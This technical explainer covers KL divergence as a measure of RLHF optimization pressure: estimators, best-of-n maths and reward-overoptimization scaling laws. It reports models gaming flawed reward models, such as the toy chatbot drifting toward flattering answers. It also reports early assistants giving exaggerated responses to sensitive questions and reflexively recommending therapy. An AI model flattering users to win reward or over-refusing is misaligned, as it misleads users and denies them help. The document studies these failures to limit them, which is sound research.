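# KL divergence from the base policy as a measure of optimization pressure

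## What does it mean to measure optimization in nats?

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a quantity from information theory, measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, in units called nats. Researchers who train AI systems use it to track how far training has moved a system from its starting point. Many also treat it as a measure of optimization pressure, meaning how strongly training has selected for a high score. This pressure matters because the score is nearly always an imperfect stand-in for what people want, and such stand-ins tend to fail once the pressure goes from light to heavy. Measuring the pressure lets designers at least try to limit it.

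### A chatbot trained on a learned score

For any prompt, the language model behind a chatbot gives a probability to every possible response, and this probability distribution is the chatbot's policy. Optimization starts from a working model, usually one its developers fine-tuned to imitate good answers written by people. That model is the base policy, which papers also call the initial policy or the reference policy.

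Developers want answers that are helpful and accurate. How well a response meets that aim is its true reward, which takes a lot of work to measure. In an April 2022 post on the mathematics of this problem, OpenAI gave the example of a claim's factual accuracy, which a person can judge only by checking carefully. Developers therefore build a substitute. They show people pairs of responses, record which response each person prefers, and train a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices. The reward model outputs one number per response, the proxy reward, which is what training directly pushes up.

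Goodhart's law, an adage from economics, describes the danger: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic reported a mild case in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Many of their early chatbots gave the same exaggerated response to every remotely sensitive question, and recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. The researchers attributed this to too much optimization for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists cruder failures, such as repeated text, sudden switches of language and nonsense. Overoptimization is the stage at which more proxy reward comes with less true reward.

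A toy version of the chatbot, with invented numbers, makes it easier to follow the later arithmetic on how far training moves the policy. Suppose the base policy answers a certain question plainly 90% of the time, thoroughly 9% of the time, and with an answer that mostly flatters the user 1% of the time. The reward model scores these answers 0, 1 and 2, because the people who supplied the comparisons tended to prefer flattering answers. After training, the shares are 16% plain, 28% thorough and 56% flattering.

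### The formula, its direction and its units

Write π for the optimized policy, π₀ for the base policy and y for a response. The KL divergence is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

To calculate the KL divergence, we divide each response's new probability by its old one and take the logarithm, then average the results, weighting each response by how often the optimized policy gives it. In the toy case, flattery has become 56 times more likely. The natural logarithm of 56 is about 4.03, and multiplying it by flattery's new probability, 0.56, gives 2.25. The thorough answers add 0.32 and the plain ones, now rarer, subtract 0.28, for a total of about 2.3. Natural logarithms give the divergence in nats and base-2 logarithms give it in bits. A nat is about 1.44 bits, so the toy chatbot's divergence is about 3.3 bits. A real chatbot faces many prompts,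 and the usual figure is an average over them.

The order of the two policies matters. Swapping them in the toy case gives 1.4 nats instead of 2.3. People in this field nearly always put the optimized policy first, so the average is over what the system now produces. A response that the base policy almost never gave adds a lot to the divergence once it is common, while one that the optimized policy has dropped adds nothing of its own. If the optimized policy produces something to which the base policy gave zero probability, the divergence is infinite.

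This direction of the KL divergence suits the concern about proxies because it grows when the trained policy favors responses that the base policy would hardly ever write. The reward model's scores are least trustworthy on those responses, since it learned from comparisons between fairly ordinary ones.

Researchers often speak of "KL distance", which Lambert calls a colloquial term. KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are identical, but it is not a true distance because its value can change when the two policies are swapped. It also violates the triangle inequality, which requires the direct distance between two points to be no greater than the total distance through a third. For small shifts, KL divergence grows with the square of the shift, so moving twice as far in the same direction produces about four times the divergence, while the divergences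 of the two halves add up to only about twice that of one half.

### Nats as selection

A nat is easiest to understand through filtering. Suppose we draw responses from the base policy and discard any that fall outside some acceptable set, which has probability p under the base policy. Each remaining response becomes 1/p times as likely as before, because the remaining responses now share all of the probability. The log of that ratio is log(1/p) for every remaining response, so the average is too. As OpenAI noted in its post, restricting the base policy to a set of probability p therefore gives a KL divergence of log(1/p) nats.

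| Share of the base policy's responses kept | Nats | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| 37 in 100 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 1 in 10 | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 100 | 4.6 | 6.6 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.9 | 10.0 |
| about 1 in 22,000 | 10.0 | 14.4 |

Nats add up over successive rounds of selection. Keeping the best tenth of the responses takes 2.3 nats, and keeping the best tenth of those takes another 2.3, for the same total of 4.6 nats as keeping the top 1% in one step. This is part of why people talk about spending nats and about a KL budget, which is an upper limit on the divergence that an optimized policy may have from the base policy.

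In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed rating any optimizing process by how small a target it hits. The score is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible outcomes divided by the number that are at least as good as the one achieved. If one in a million outcomes is at least as good, the score is about 20 bits. The count needs a prior measure, which specifies how probable each outcome would be without optimization. For a chatbot, the base policy provides this measure. One reader objected in a comment on the post that the metric doesn't account for the number of trials. That is correct, and it is also true of KL divergence, which measures how unusual the result is relative to the base policy, regardless of how much computation produced it.

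Best-of-n sampling comes close to pure selection. It draws n responses from the base policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. This resembles keeping the top 1/n of the distribution, and the resulting KL divergence from the base policy is a little below log n nats.

The other is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed at MIRI as a safer alternative to a system that maximizes its score. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, illustrated the problem with a machine that is told to make money on the stock market and does so without taking into account whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer with setting q ranks the base policy's actions by proxy reward and samples at random from the best-scoring fraction q. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives the formal version. An action above the cutoff gets its base probability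 divided by q, an action below it gets zero, and an action that straddles the cutoff gets the remaining probability. At q = 1 the quantilizer is the base policy, and as q shrinks toward zero it approaches always taking the best-scoring action that the base policy could take.

The surviving set has base probability q, so by the selection argument the quantilizer's KL divergence from the base policy is log(1/q) nats, or slightly less if an action straddles the cutoff. The quantilizer also makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base policy. The KL divergence alone does not guarantee this bound, because it is an average of log ratios and can be small even when a few of the ratios are very large.

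### The most proxy reward for a given number of nats

Filtering treats every response above the line alike, which is wasteful if the aim is to squeeze the most proxy reward out of a KL budget. The best policy for that purpose comes out of a short derivation. Start from the objective that developers commonly use in training, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states in its textbook form:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

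Here r is the proxy reward, and the second term is the KL penalty. The coefficient β works as a price, in units of reward, for each nat of movement. Now define a new distribution by multiplying each base probability by the exponential of the scaled reward:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The constant Z makes the probabilities add up to one. This is the tilted policy. Solve the second equation for r(y), put the result into the first, and the objective becomes

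$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on π. The second is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise, so the tilted policy is the unique optimum of the penalized objective. It also earns the most proxy reward of any policy with the same KL divergence or less, because a policy that earned more would score higher on J. Lowering β increases both the tilted policy's proxy reward and its KL divergence in nats.

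The trained chatbot in the toy example is a tilted policy with β at about 0.35. Tilting multiplies the weight of thorough answers by 18 and that of flattering ones by about 320, then rescales. This raises the average proxy reward from 0.11 to 1.40, the highest possible at a KL divergence of 2.3 nats. A quantilizer that keeps the top tenth of answers has the same KL divergence, but it gives thorough answers 90% of the time and flattering ones 10% of the time, so its average proxy reward is only 1.10. If users get a value of 1 from a thorough answer and nothing from the other two kinds, however, the quantilizer's true reward is 0.90 and the tilted policy's is 0.28. The tilted policy does worse because it is optimized for the reward model's scores, including the mistakenly high ones for flattering answers.

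The formula for the tilted policy has the same form as Bayes' rule. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the base policy as a prior and the exponential of the reward as evidence, which makes the tilted policy the posterior. For example, if the reward of a text is the log probability that it is inoffensive and β is 1, the tilted policy is the base policy conditioned on the text being inoffensive. Filtering is the special case in which the evidence either rules a response out or leaves its weight unchanged. If 2% of a chatbot's responses contain a curse, removing them and rescaling the probabilities of the rest produces a policy with a KL divergence of 0.02 nats from the base policy.

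This account also explains what goes wrong without a KL term. The best policy is then the one that gives the single highest-scoring response every time. Korbak and colleagues point out that this collapse would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, so it is a separate problem from Goodhart's law. They conclude that reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) is the wrong framework for tuning language models, but one can accept their equations without going that far. Their account is less useful for choosing a safe KL budget. They concede that it gives limited guidance on choosing settings such as β, and updating on evidence from a faulty reward model will carry the fault into the resulting policy.

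### From training aid to yardstick

KL penalties appeared in work on dialogue systems before large language models became popular, but the use of KL to measure optimization grew out of OpenAI's work on summarization. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarize Reddit posts. They subtracted a KL penalty from the reward to keep the policy from collapsing onto one kind of output and to keep its outputs similar to those the reward model had learned from. They then varied the strength of the penalty and asked people to judge the results. Light optimization improved the summaries and heavy optimization made them worse. The researchers remarked in a footnote that KL from the supervised baseline could serve as "a distance metric", and they listed it for their policies, including 14 and 18 nats for the two final models. If optimization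 only selected among the baseline's summaries, 14 nats would mean picking one in 1.2 million.

By 2022, researchers had begun to rely less on KL divergence as a penalty while still using it as a measure. Bai and colleagues set their penalty coefficient at 0.001, and because divergences were typically under 100 nats, the penalty was less than 0.1 reward points. They suspected it might be wholly unnecessary. They still plotted reward against the square root of the KL divergence, and suggested that such curves could roughly predict how much a policy must change to reach a given reward.

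In a post the same month, OpenAI wrote, "The KL divergence measures how much optimization we have done." It reported that in settings such as summarization, reinforcement learning could typically reach around 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. It also warned that "not all nats are equal", because different methods get different amounts of improvement from the same divergence. Later that year, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) plotted true reward against KL divergence, described the divergence as "a resource to be spent", and gave a similar warning about comparing methods.

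Later work kept describing KL divergence as a measure of optimization but repeated the warnings less often. A figure caption in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes it without qualification as "measuring the degree of optimization". Some developers treat the divergence as a budget, and according to *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), they often adjust β during training to hold it near a target value. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) instead treats the square root of the KL divergence as the budget and compares training methods by how well they use it. Lambert reports that as of 2026 most implementations of training from human feedback still control optimization through the KL divergence from a reference policy.

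## How is the KL divergence of an optimized policy calculated?

The calculation depends on the optimization method. For best-of-n sampling, a short formula gives the KL divergence, or at least an upper bound on it, without needing any sampled responses. Training changes response probabilities in ways no formula predicts, so researchers have to estimate a trained policy's KL divergence from samples.

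### The best-of-n formula

A response's rank u is the share of the base policy's output for the same prompt that has a lower proxy reward, so a response with u = 0.9 scores higher than 90% of that output. If there are no ties and each individual response has negligible probability, the rank of a random response from the base policy is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the base policy and keeps the one with the highest rank.

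The highest of n ranks is below u only if all n of them are, which has probability uⁿ. Differentiating this gives the density of the winning rank, n uⁿ⁻¹. The base policy's density is 1 at every rank, so n uⁿ⁻¹ is also the ratio of a response's new probability to its old one. With n = 4, for example, a response at the very top becomes four times as likely and one at the median becomes half as likely. The KL divergence is the average log of this ratio under the new density:

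$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\log n + (n-1)\log u\right] = \log n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u]$$

Here E stands for the average over winning ranks. Integration by parts gives −1/n for the average of log u, so

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Only the reward model's ranking of the responses matters here, and even two reward models with completely different rankings will produce the same KL divergence at the same n.

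| n | Best-of-n, in nats | Keeping only the top 1/n, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.39 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 4.16 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 6.91 |
| 8,192 | 8.01 | 9.01 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 11.0 |

For large n, best-of-n has a KL divergence from the base policy one nat lower than sampling only from the top 1/n of the base policy's outputs. Best-of-n is less strict because there is about a 37% chance that none of the n draws lands in the top 1/n, in which case it selects an output below that cutoff.

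Each doubling of n adds only about 0.7 nats, so reaching 10 nats takes around 60,000 samples per prompt. OpenAI therefore considered the method suitable only for small amounts of optimization. By the same formula, reaching 20 nats would take about 1.3 billion samples per prompt.

### Ties and likely responses

OpenAI gave the formula for distributions without point masses, where no single outcome has a probability above zero. Language models don't meet this condition, because they build responses from a finite vocabulary and each possible response has a probability above zero. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that for such models the formula is an upper bound on the KL divergence and can be far too high.

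Their simplest example is a model with two equally likely responses, one better than the other. Best-of-n returns the worse one only if it is drawn all n times, which has probability 1/2ⁿ. At n = 4 the true divergence is 0.46 nats, while the formula gives 0.64. At n = 64 the values are 0.69 and 3.17, and at n = 60,000 they are 0.69 and 10.

The true KL divergence cannot exceed log 2, or about 0.69 nats, because a response with base probability 1/2 can at most double in probability. The same limit applies whenever the best response has base probability 1/2, however many other responses there are, because best-of-n makes none of the others more likely. In general, the limit is log(1/p), where p is the base probability of the best response.

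The toy chatbot shows the same effect. Best-of-10 sampling moves it 0.90 nats from its base policy, not the 1.40 that the formula gives.

Tied scores have the same effect even when every response is rare. Suppose a reward model scores responses only as pass or fail, the base policy passes half the time, and best-of-n chooses at random among the passing responses. The divergence again stays below log 2.

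Beirami and colleagues showed that the formula's error is at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability of the most likely response. For an answer of several paragraphs, that probability is tiny, so the formula is nearly exact as long as scores don't tie. The formula can be less accurate for short factual answers. When the researchers tested Google's Gemma 9B model on prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", it was already loose at n of about 20.

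When the formula is wrong, it overestimates the KL divergence, so a KL budget that relies on it is stricter than it looks. Published curves that use the formula also understate how much reward best-of-n gains per nat.

Beirami and colleagues also proposed a better estimate, which uses the base probability ε of the response that won. Write K for the figure from the usual formula, and m = (1 − ε)ⁿ for the chance that n fresh draws would all miss that response. The estimate is then

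$$m\,\bigl[K + (n-1)\log(1-\varepsilon)\bigr] + (1-m)\log\frac{1-m}{\varepsilon}$$

This estimate is close to the usual formula when nε is tiny and approaches log(1/ε) when nε is large. It has been proved never to exceed the usual formula. It is also conjectured never to fall below the true divergence on average, which held in tens of thousands of random numerical tests.

A system that keeps drawing until a response reaches a fixed score only filters the base policy's responses, so its divergence is log(1/w), where w is the base policy's chance of reaching that score. w is usually unknown, but Beirami and colleagues found that the divergence can be estimated from the number of draws alone. If the system succeeds on draw M, the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M − 1) is an unbiased estimate, meaning that its average equals the true divergence. Success on the tenth draw gives an estimate of 2.83 nats,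 and success on the first gives zero.

### Adding up the tokens

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the prompt x and the tokens so far. The log of a product is a sum, so the log-ratio for a response of T tokens is

$$\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_0(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})}$$

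To estimate a trained policy's KL divergence from the base policy, researchers sample a response from the trained policy and run the same text through the base policy. At each token, they subtract the base policy's log probability from the trained policy's, then add up the differences. Suppose the trained policy gave three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.4, and the base policy gave them 0.25, 0.9 and 0.5. The differences are 0.69, 0 and −0.22, for a total of 0.47 nats. An exact figure would require this sum for every possible response, and the number of possible responses is unlimited, so researchers average over a sample of responses and then over a set of prompts.

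The average over prompts does not show how the divergence is distributed among them. A mean of 5 nats could come from a policy that diverged by 5 nats on every prompt, or from one that diverged by 50 nats on a tenth of the prompts and not at all on the rest.

Many training logs show the divergence per token, which is much smaller than the total for the whole response. At 0.01 nats per token, a 100-token reply has a total divergence of 1 nat, and a 10,000-token chain of reasoning has a total of 100 nats. The total is the better figure for limiting divergence, because most of a policy's divergence can come from a few decisive tokens.

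The per-token average also depends on how it is calculated. If a 10-token response has a total of 1 nat and a 1,000-token response has a total of 10 nats, dividing all the nats by all the tokens gives 0.011 nats per token. Dividing each response's total by its own length and then averaging the results gives 0.055, about five times as much. The mean per response is 5.5 nats.

### Three estimators

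A single sampled response gives a noisy estimate, and quantities other than the log-ratio can also be averaged to estimate the divergence. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compared three estimators that have since become standard. Each is a function of ρ = π₀(y)/π(y), the base policy's probability for the sampled response divided by the optimized policy's. Schulman tested them on pairs of normal distributions, where the true divergence is known.

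| Estimator | Formula | Bias at 0.005 nats | Standard deviation at 0.005 nats | Bias at 0.5 nats | Standard deviation at 0.5 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | −log ρ | 0 | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| k2 | ½(log ρ)² | 0.002 | 1.42 | 0.25 | 1.73 |
| k3 | ρ − 1 − log ρ | 0 | 1.42 | 0 | 1.7 |

The biases and standard deviations are multiples of the true divergence.

The estimator k1 is the log-ratio. It is unbiased, but it is negative for any response that the optimized policy has made less likely, and the positive and negative values largely cancel. With few samples, the estimate can be negative, which is impossible for a true KL divergence.

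The k2 estimator squares the log-ratio, so it never gives negative values. Its estimate is close to the KL divergence when the two policies are similar and becomes less accurate as they grow further apart.

Schulman got k3 by adding ρ − 1 to k1. Because ρ averages 1 over the optimized policy's responses, the added term doesn't change the expected estimate, but it offsets much of k1's noise. It also keeps every sample's estimate at or above zero, because log ρ is never more than ρ − 1.

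In the toy chatbot, whose true divergence is 2.3 nats, k1 is −1.7 for a plain answer, 1.1 for a thorough one and 4.0 for a flattering one. When each answer is weighted by how often the trained chatbot gives it, k1 and k3 both average 2.3, but the standard deviation of k3 is about half that of k1. The average of k2 is 5.0, more than double the true divergence.

Schulman concluded that k3 "appears to be a strictly better estimator", but he only tested divergences up to half a nat. At larger divergences, k3 can be much worse than k1. In *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) trained GPT-2, a small language model, to write positive film reviews, and drew 4,000 responses to each of 512 prompts. The divergence was 6.76 nats, and k1 gave this value with a standard deviation of 0.16. Applied to whole responses, k3 gave 6.28 with a standard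 deviation of 2.54.

Negative reviews caused the trouble. The base policy wrote them often but the trained policy wrote them very rarely, so ρ was enormous whenever one appeared in the sample. For some prompts, the variance of k3 has no upper limit. In theory k3 is still unbiased, and Amini and colleagues attribute the low average to numerical instability in calculating ρ.

Their alternative uses the probabilities that both models already compute for every token in the vocabulary at each position in a sampled response. It calculates the exact KL divergence between the two next-token distributions at each position and adds these up along the response. The estimate is unbiased and never negative, and its variance is never higher than k1's. In the film-review test, the standard deviation fell from 0.16 to 0.11 with little extra computation.

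### Sound values, wrong gradients

Developers also use these estimators inside training, to apply the KL penalty. Training needs a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters θ changes the KL divergence fastest. For samples from the current policy, the correct gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y)\right]$$

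Developers commonly either subtract the estimator from each response's proxy reward as a fixed number, or add it to the training loss and let the software differentiate it. These options are not interchangeable, because differentiation treats the sampled responses as given and ignores how changing the parameters also changes which responses the policy produces.

Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, worked out the gradient that each estimator gives when it is used in the loss. Differentiating k1 leaves only ∇log π(y), which doesn't involve the base policy and averages to zero because the probabilities always add up to one. k1 therefore adds noise but no penalty, even though it is an unbiased estimate of the divergence. Differentiating k2 gives the correct gradient, even though k2 is the only one of the three whose value is biased. Differentiating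 k3 gives the gradient of the KL divergence with the two policies swapped.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) reached the same conclusions four months later in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*. They present the equivalence between k2 in the loss and k1 in the reward as new, although Tang and Munos had already shown that k2's gradient is correct. They add a clear account of the error in k3's gradient. The correct gradient weights each response by −log ρ, and k3 in the loss replaces this with 1 − ρ. The two nearly agree when ρ is close to 1. But for the toy chatbot's flattering answers, the correct weight is 4.0 and k3's is 0.98, so the penalty is about four times too weak on the responses that training has made more likely by the largest factor. On plain answers, which the trained chatbot gives less often, k3's weight is −4.6 when it should be −1.7.

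This matters because GRPO, the method used to train the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, normally puts k3 in the loss. The older method PPO typically puts k1 in the reward. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained two open models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems to see how much the choice matters.

| Estimator and place | Average gradient | Training runs by Shah and colleagues |
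|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Correct | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | Zero | Unstable at several penalty strengths |
| k3 in the reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse at every strength |
| k3 in the loss | Biased | Stable, but less accurate than k1 in the reward |

With a light penalty, Qwen2.5-7B scored on average 6% higher in relative terms on mathematics tests with k1 in the reward than with k3 in the loss, and 19% higher on college science questions outside its training. For Llama-3.1-8B, the gains were 16% on mathematics and 4% on science. Putting the same estimator in both the reward and the loss also makes the gradient correct, and it also beat k3 in the loss in a shorter test. These runs based the reward on a check of the final answer, so they provide evidence about stability and accuracy but don't test whether a correct penalty prevents overoptimization of a faulty reward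 model.

Liu and colleagues found that using k1 in the loss was nearly indistinguishable from having no penalty, while Shah and colleagues saw some runs become unstable. Both results fit the explanation that k1 in the loss adds only noise, since runs differ in how much noise they can tolerate.

Calculating the penalty token by token introduces another error, because an early token affects everything that follows. An opening compliment might be only slightly more likely than before and still lead to a paragraph that the base policy would hardly ever write. The correct gradient for the whole response therefore weights each token by its own log-ratio plus those of all later tokens. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) explains that a token-level penalty uses only the token's own log-ratio. Liu and colleagues' result for k2 treats the whole response as a single action, so applying k2 to each token separately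 gives only part of the gradient.

A training run can log an accurate KL curve from the k1 or k3 estimator even when its penalty follows a different gradient from that of the KL divergence. But the penalty coefficient β is a poor guide to how far a policy has moved from the base policy, because two runs with the same β can apply quite different penalties.

### What a paper has to state

A KL divergence of 0.05, reported without further details, could correspond to almost any amount of optimization. The most basic detail is which policy is the base. Some methods replace the reference policy during training, including ProRL, which Liu and colleagues cite and which does so periodically. Each replacement resets the logged divergence to zero, even though the policy is still just as far from the original base policy.

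A paper should also state the direction of the divergence, the unit, and whether the figure is per response or per token. If it is per token, readers need the average response length and the method of averaging. The paper should also say which prompts the researchers used and, preferably, how the divergence varies among them.

For best-of-n, a paper should say whether it calculated the KL divergence from the formula or estimated it, and whether many samples have tied scores. For a trained policy, it should name the estimator and give the number of samples and the margin of error.

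The samples need a description too. PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, the documentation for one implementation of k3, warns that the estimate is unbiased only if the tokens came from the policy being measured. Text from an earlier checkpoint breaks this condition, as does text sampled at a different temperature (the setting that controls how random the output is) from the one used to compute the probabilities. Such errors are worth ruling out before interpreting a high KL, because according to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, a very large KL usually means a bug or a broken model.

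A researcher might usefully report a KL divergence of 12.3 nats per response from the initial supervised model, with a standard error of 0.2, and explain that it was calculated with the k1 estimator on 4,000 responses to 500 held-out prompts. The researcher would also note that the responses were sampled from the final policy at temperature 1 and averaged 240 tokens.

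## How does true reward change as KL divergence grows?

True reward usually rises at first, levels off and then falls. In the toy chatbot example, users want thorough answers, but the reward model scores flattering ones higher. Best-of-n therefore returns a thorough answer if at least one of the n draws is thorough and none is flattering. This happens 56% of the time at n = 10, 71% at n = 25 and 37% at n = 100, where the KL divergences are 0.9, 2.0 and 3.1 nats. Increasing n at first mainly replaces plain answers with thorough ones, but a large sample is likely to include a flattering answer, which best-of-n then returns.

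Stiennon and colleagues had people judge their summaries, but tracing the whole curve in detail that way would take a great many expensive ratings.

### A large reward model in place of people

Gao and colleagues avoided this cost by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They called it the gold reward model and defined its score as the true reward.

The base policies were GPT-3 models with 1.2 or 6 billion parameters, fine-tuned on answers written by people. A base policy generated pairs of responses to a broad range of instructions, and the gold model marked the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. This produced 100,000 synthetic comparisons. The researchers kept 10% for testing and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized the policy against each proxy, using best-of-n or reinforcement learning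 with PPO, and scored the results with the gold model. They shifted the scores so that the base policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of one.

One example is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The table shows which of the 1.2-billion-parameter policy's answers a 12-million-parameter proxy reward model chose in best-of-n sampling.

| n | Subject of the chosen answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
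|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy score never falls, while the gold score rises, falls and rises again. The curve is smooth only after averaging over many prompts. The gold model also rated "pothole" above the correct answer, "sponge". Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't capture this kind of error, the gap between the labels and what people want. Their curves therefore show how well a small reward model stands in for a larger one, and a policy judged by people could start to get worse at a lower KL divergence.

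### The two fitted curves

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n, the average gold reward closely followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d)$$

and for reinforcement learning it followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The coefficients a and b, which the paper writes as α and β, are fitted separately for each method and reward model. In both formulas, the term with a produces the early gains and the term with b produces the later losses.

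The best-of-n curve peaks where its slope, a − 2bd, is zero, which is at d = a/2b. The KL divergence there is a²/4b² and the gold reward is a²/4b. (A figure caption in the paper mistakenly gives a/2b, the value of d at the peak, as the highest score.) The gold reward returns to the base policy's level at d = a/b, which is twice the peak's d and four times its KL divergence.

For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b log d − b, so the gold reward peaks at log d = a/b − 1, where it equals b times d. It returns to zero when d is e times larger, at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. The curve therefore falls much more gently than the best-of-n curve.

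The invented coefficients in this example are a = 0.6 and b = 0.12 for best-of-n, and a = 0.5 and b = 0.2 for reinforcement learning.

| KL divergence, in nats | Gold reward, best-of-n | Gold reward, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| 20 | 0.28 | 0.90 |
| 40 | −1.01 | 0.83 |

With best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at 0.75, at a KL divergence of 6.25 nats (d = 2.5). Reaching that peak takes about 1,400 samples per prompt, but about six samples are enough to reach 1 nat, which brings almost two thirds of the gain. With reinforcement learning, the gold reward peaks at 0.90, at about 20 nats (d = 4.48). Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n, both to improve the policy and to overoptimize it.

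The position of the reinforcement learning peak is very sensitive to the coefficients because it depends exponentially on a/b. If b were 0.18 instead of 0.20, the peak would move from 20 nats to 35. The same 10% cut would move the best-of-n peak only from 6.3 nats to 7.7. A KL budget set from a fitted curve is therefore uncertain too, but the curve is so flat near the top that a moderate error reduces the reward only slightly. In the example, any budget between 10 and 40 nats gives at least 92% of the maximum average gold reward.

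The best evidence for the best-of-n formula is that it predicted new results, since a curve with two free coefficients can fit a lot of data. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the results fell close to the predicted curve. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the curve to the low-KL part of each run and checked it against the rest. This test is weaker because they had already seen the data when they chose the formula.

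The slope of the reinforcement learning formula becomes infinite as d approaches zero, and the researchers say the formula probably doesn't hold there. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) keeps the slope finite, but it made the extrapolations substantially worse. The researchers found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward, which grew roughly in proportion to d, but a straight line predicted it poorly.

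### Bigger reward models, more data, bigger policies

To test the effect of reward model size, Gao and colleagues used the 1.2-billion-parameter policy and 90,000 training comparisons. Larger proxy reward models gave higher gold rewards, and the coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. For reinforcement learning, a single value of a fitted every size, and only b fell as size increased. Because a is the gold reward at one nat, where log d is zero, the fitted curves give the same gold reward there for every size. The advantage of the larger models then grows as the policy moves further from the base policy. In the illustration, reducing b from 0.20 to 0.18 also raises the peak gold reward by about a fifth.

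More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, reward models of every size predicted the gold model's preferences barely better than chance. Repeating the same data didn't help. Four passes through 2,000 comparisons left the average test loss at 0.684, close to the 0.693 expected from guessing, while one pass through 8,000 lowered it to 0.655. Gao and colleagues couldn't find a clean rule for how a and b depend on the amount of data. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) have since found that the peak itself grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

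In these experiments, the larger policy did not exploit flaws in the reward model any sooner than the smaller one. The 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the 1.2-billion-parameter one because it performed better to begin with, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. The gap between proxy and gold reward was also nearly the same. If this held generally, developers could keep the same KL budget when they moved to a larger policy, but the experiments covered only two policy sizes.

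A KL divergence that is safe for one model may not be safe for another, even within the same family. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) studies a training method that rewards randomness in the policy's output instead of closeness to the base policy. Under this method, the 2.8-billion-parameter version of Pythia, a family of open language models, became badly overoptimized at KL divergences that the 1-billion and 6.9-billion versions reached without an immediate collapse. Because the middle size did worst, a simple correction for size wouldn't have predicted the safe range.

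### Goodhart effects in the coefficients

Gao and colleagues interpret a and b using a 2018 taxonomy by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, which divides Goodhart failures into four kinds.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. Suppose the proxy reward is the true reward X plus independent noise Z, both normally distributed with mean zero. Among responses with proxy reward x, the average true reward is then

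$$x\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If the noise varies as much as the true reward, selecting the highest scores still raises the true reward, but on average by only half as much as it raises the scores. The researchers therefore see regressional Goodhart early in the curve, as the gap between a and the steeper slope of the proxy reward.

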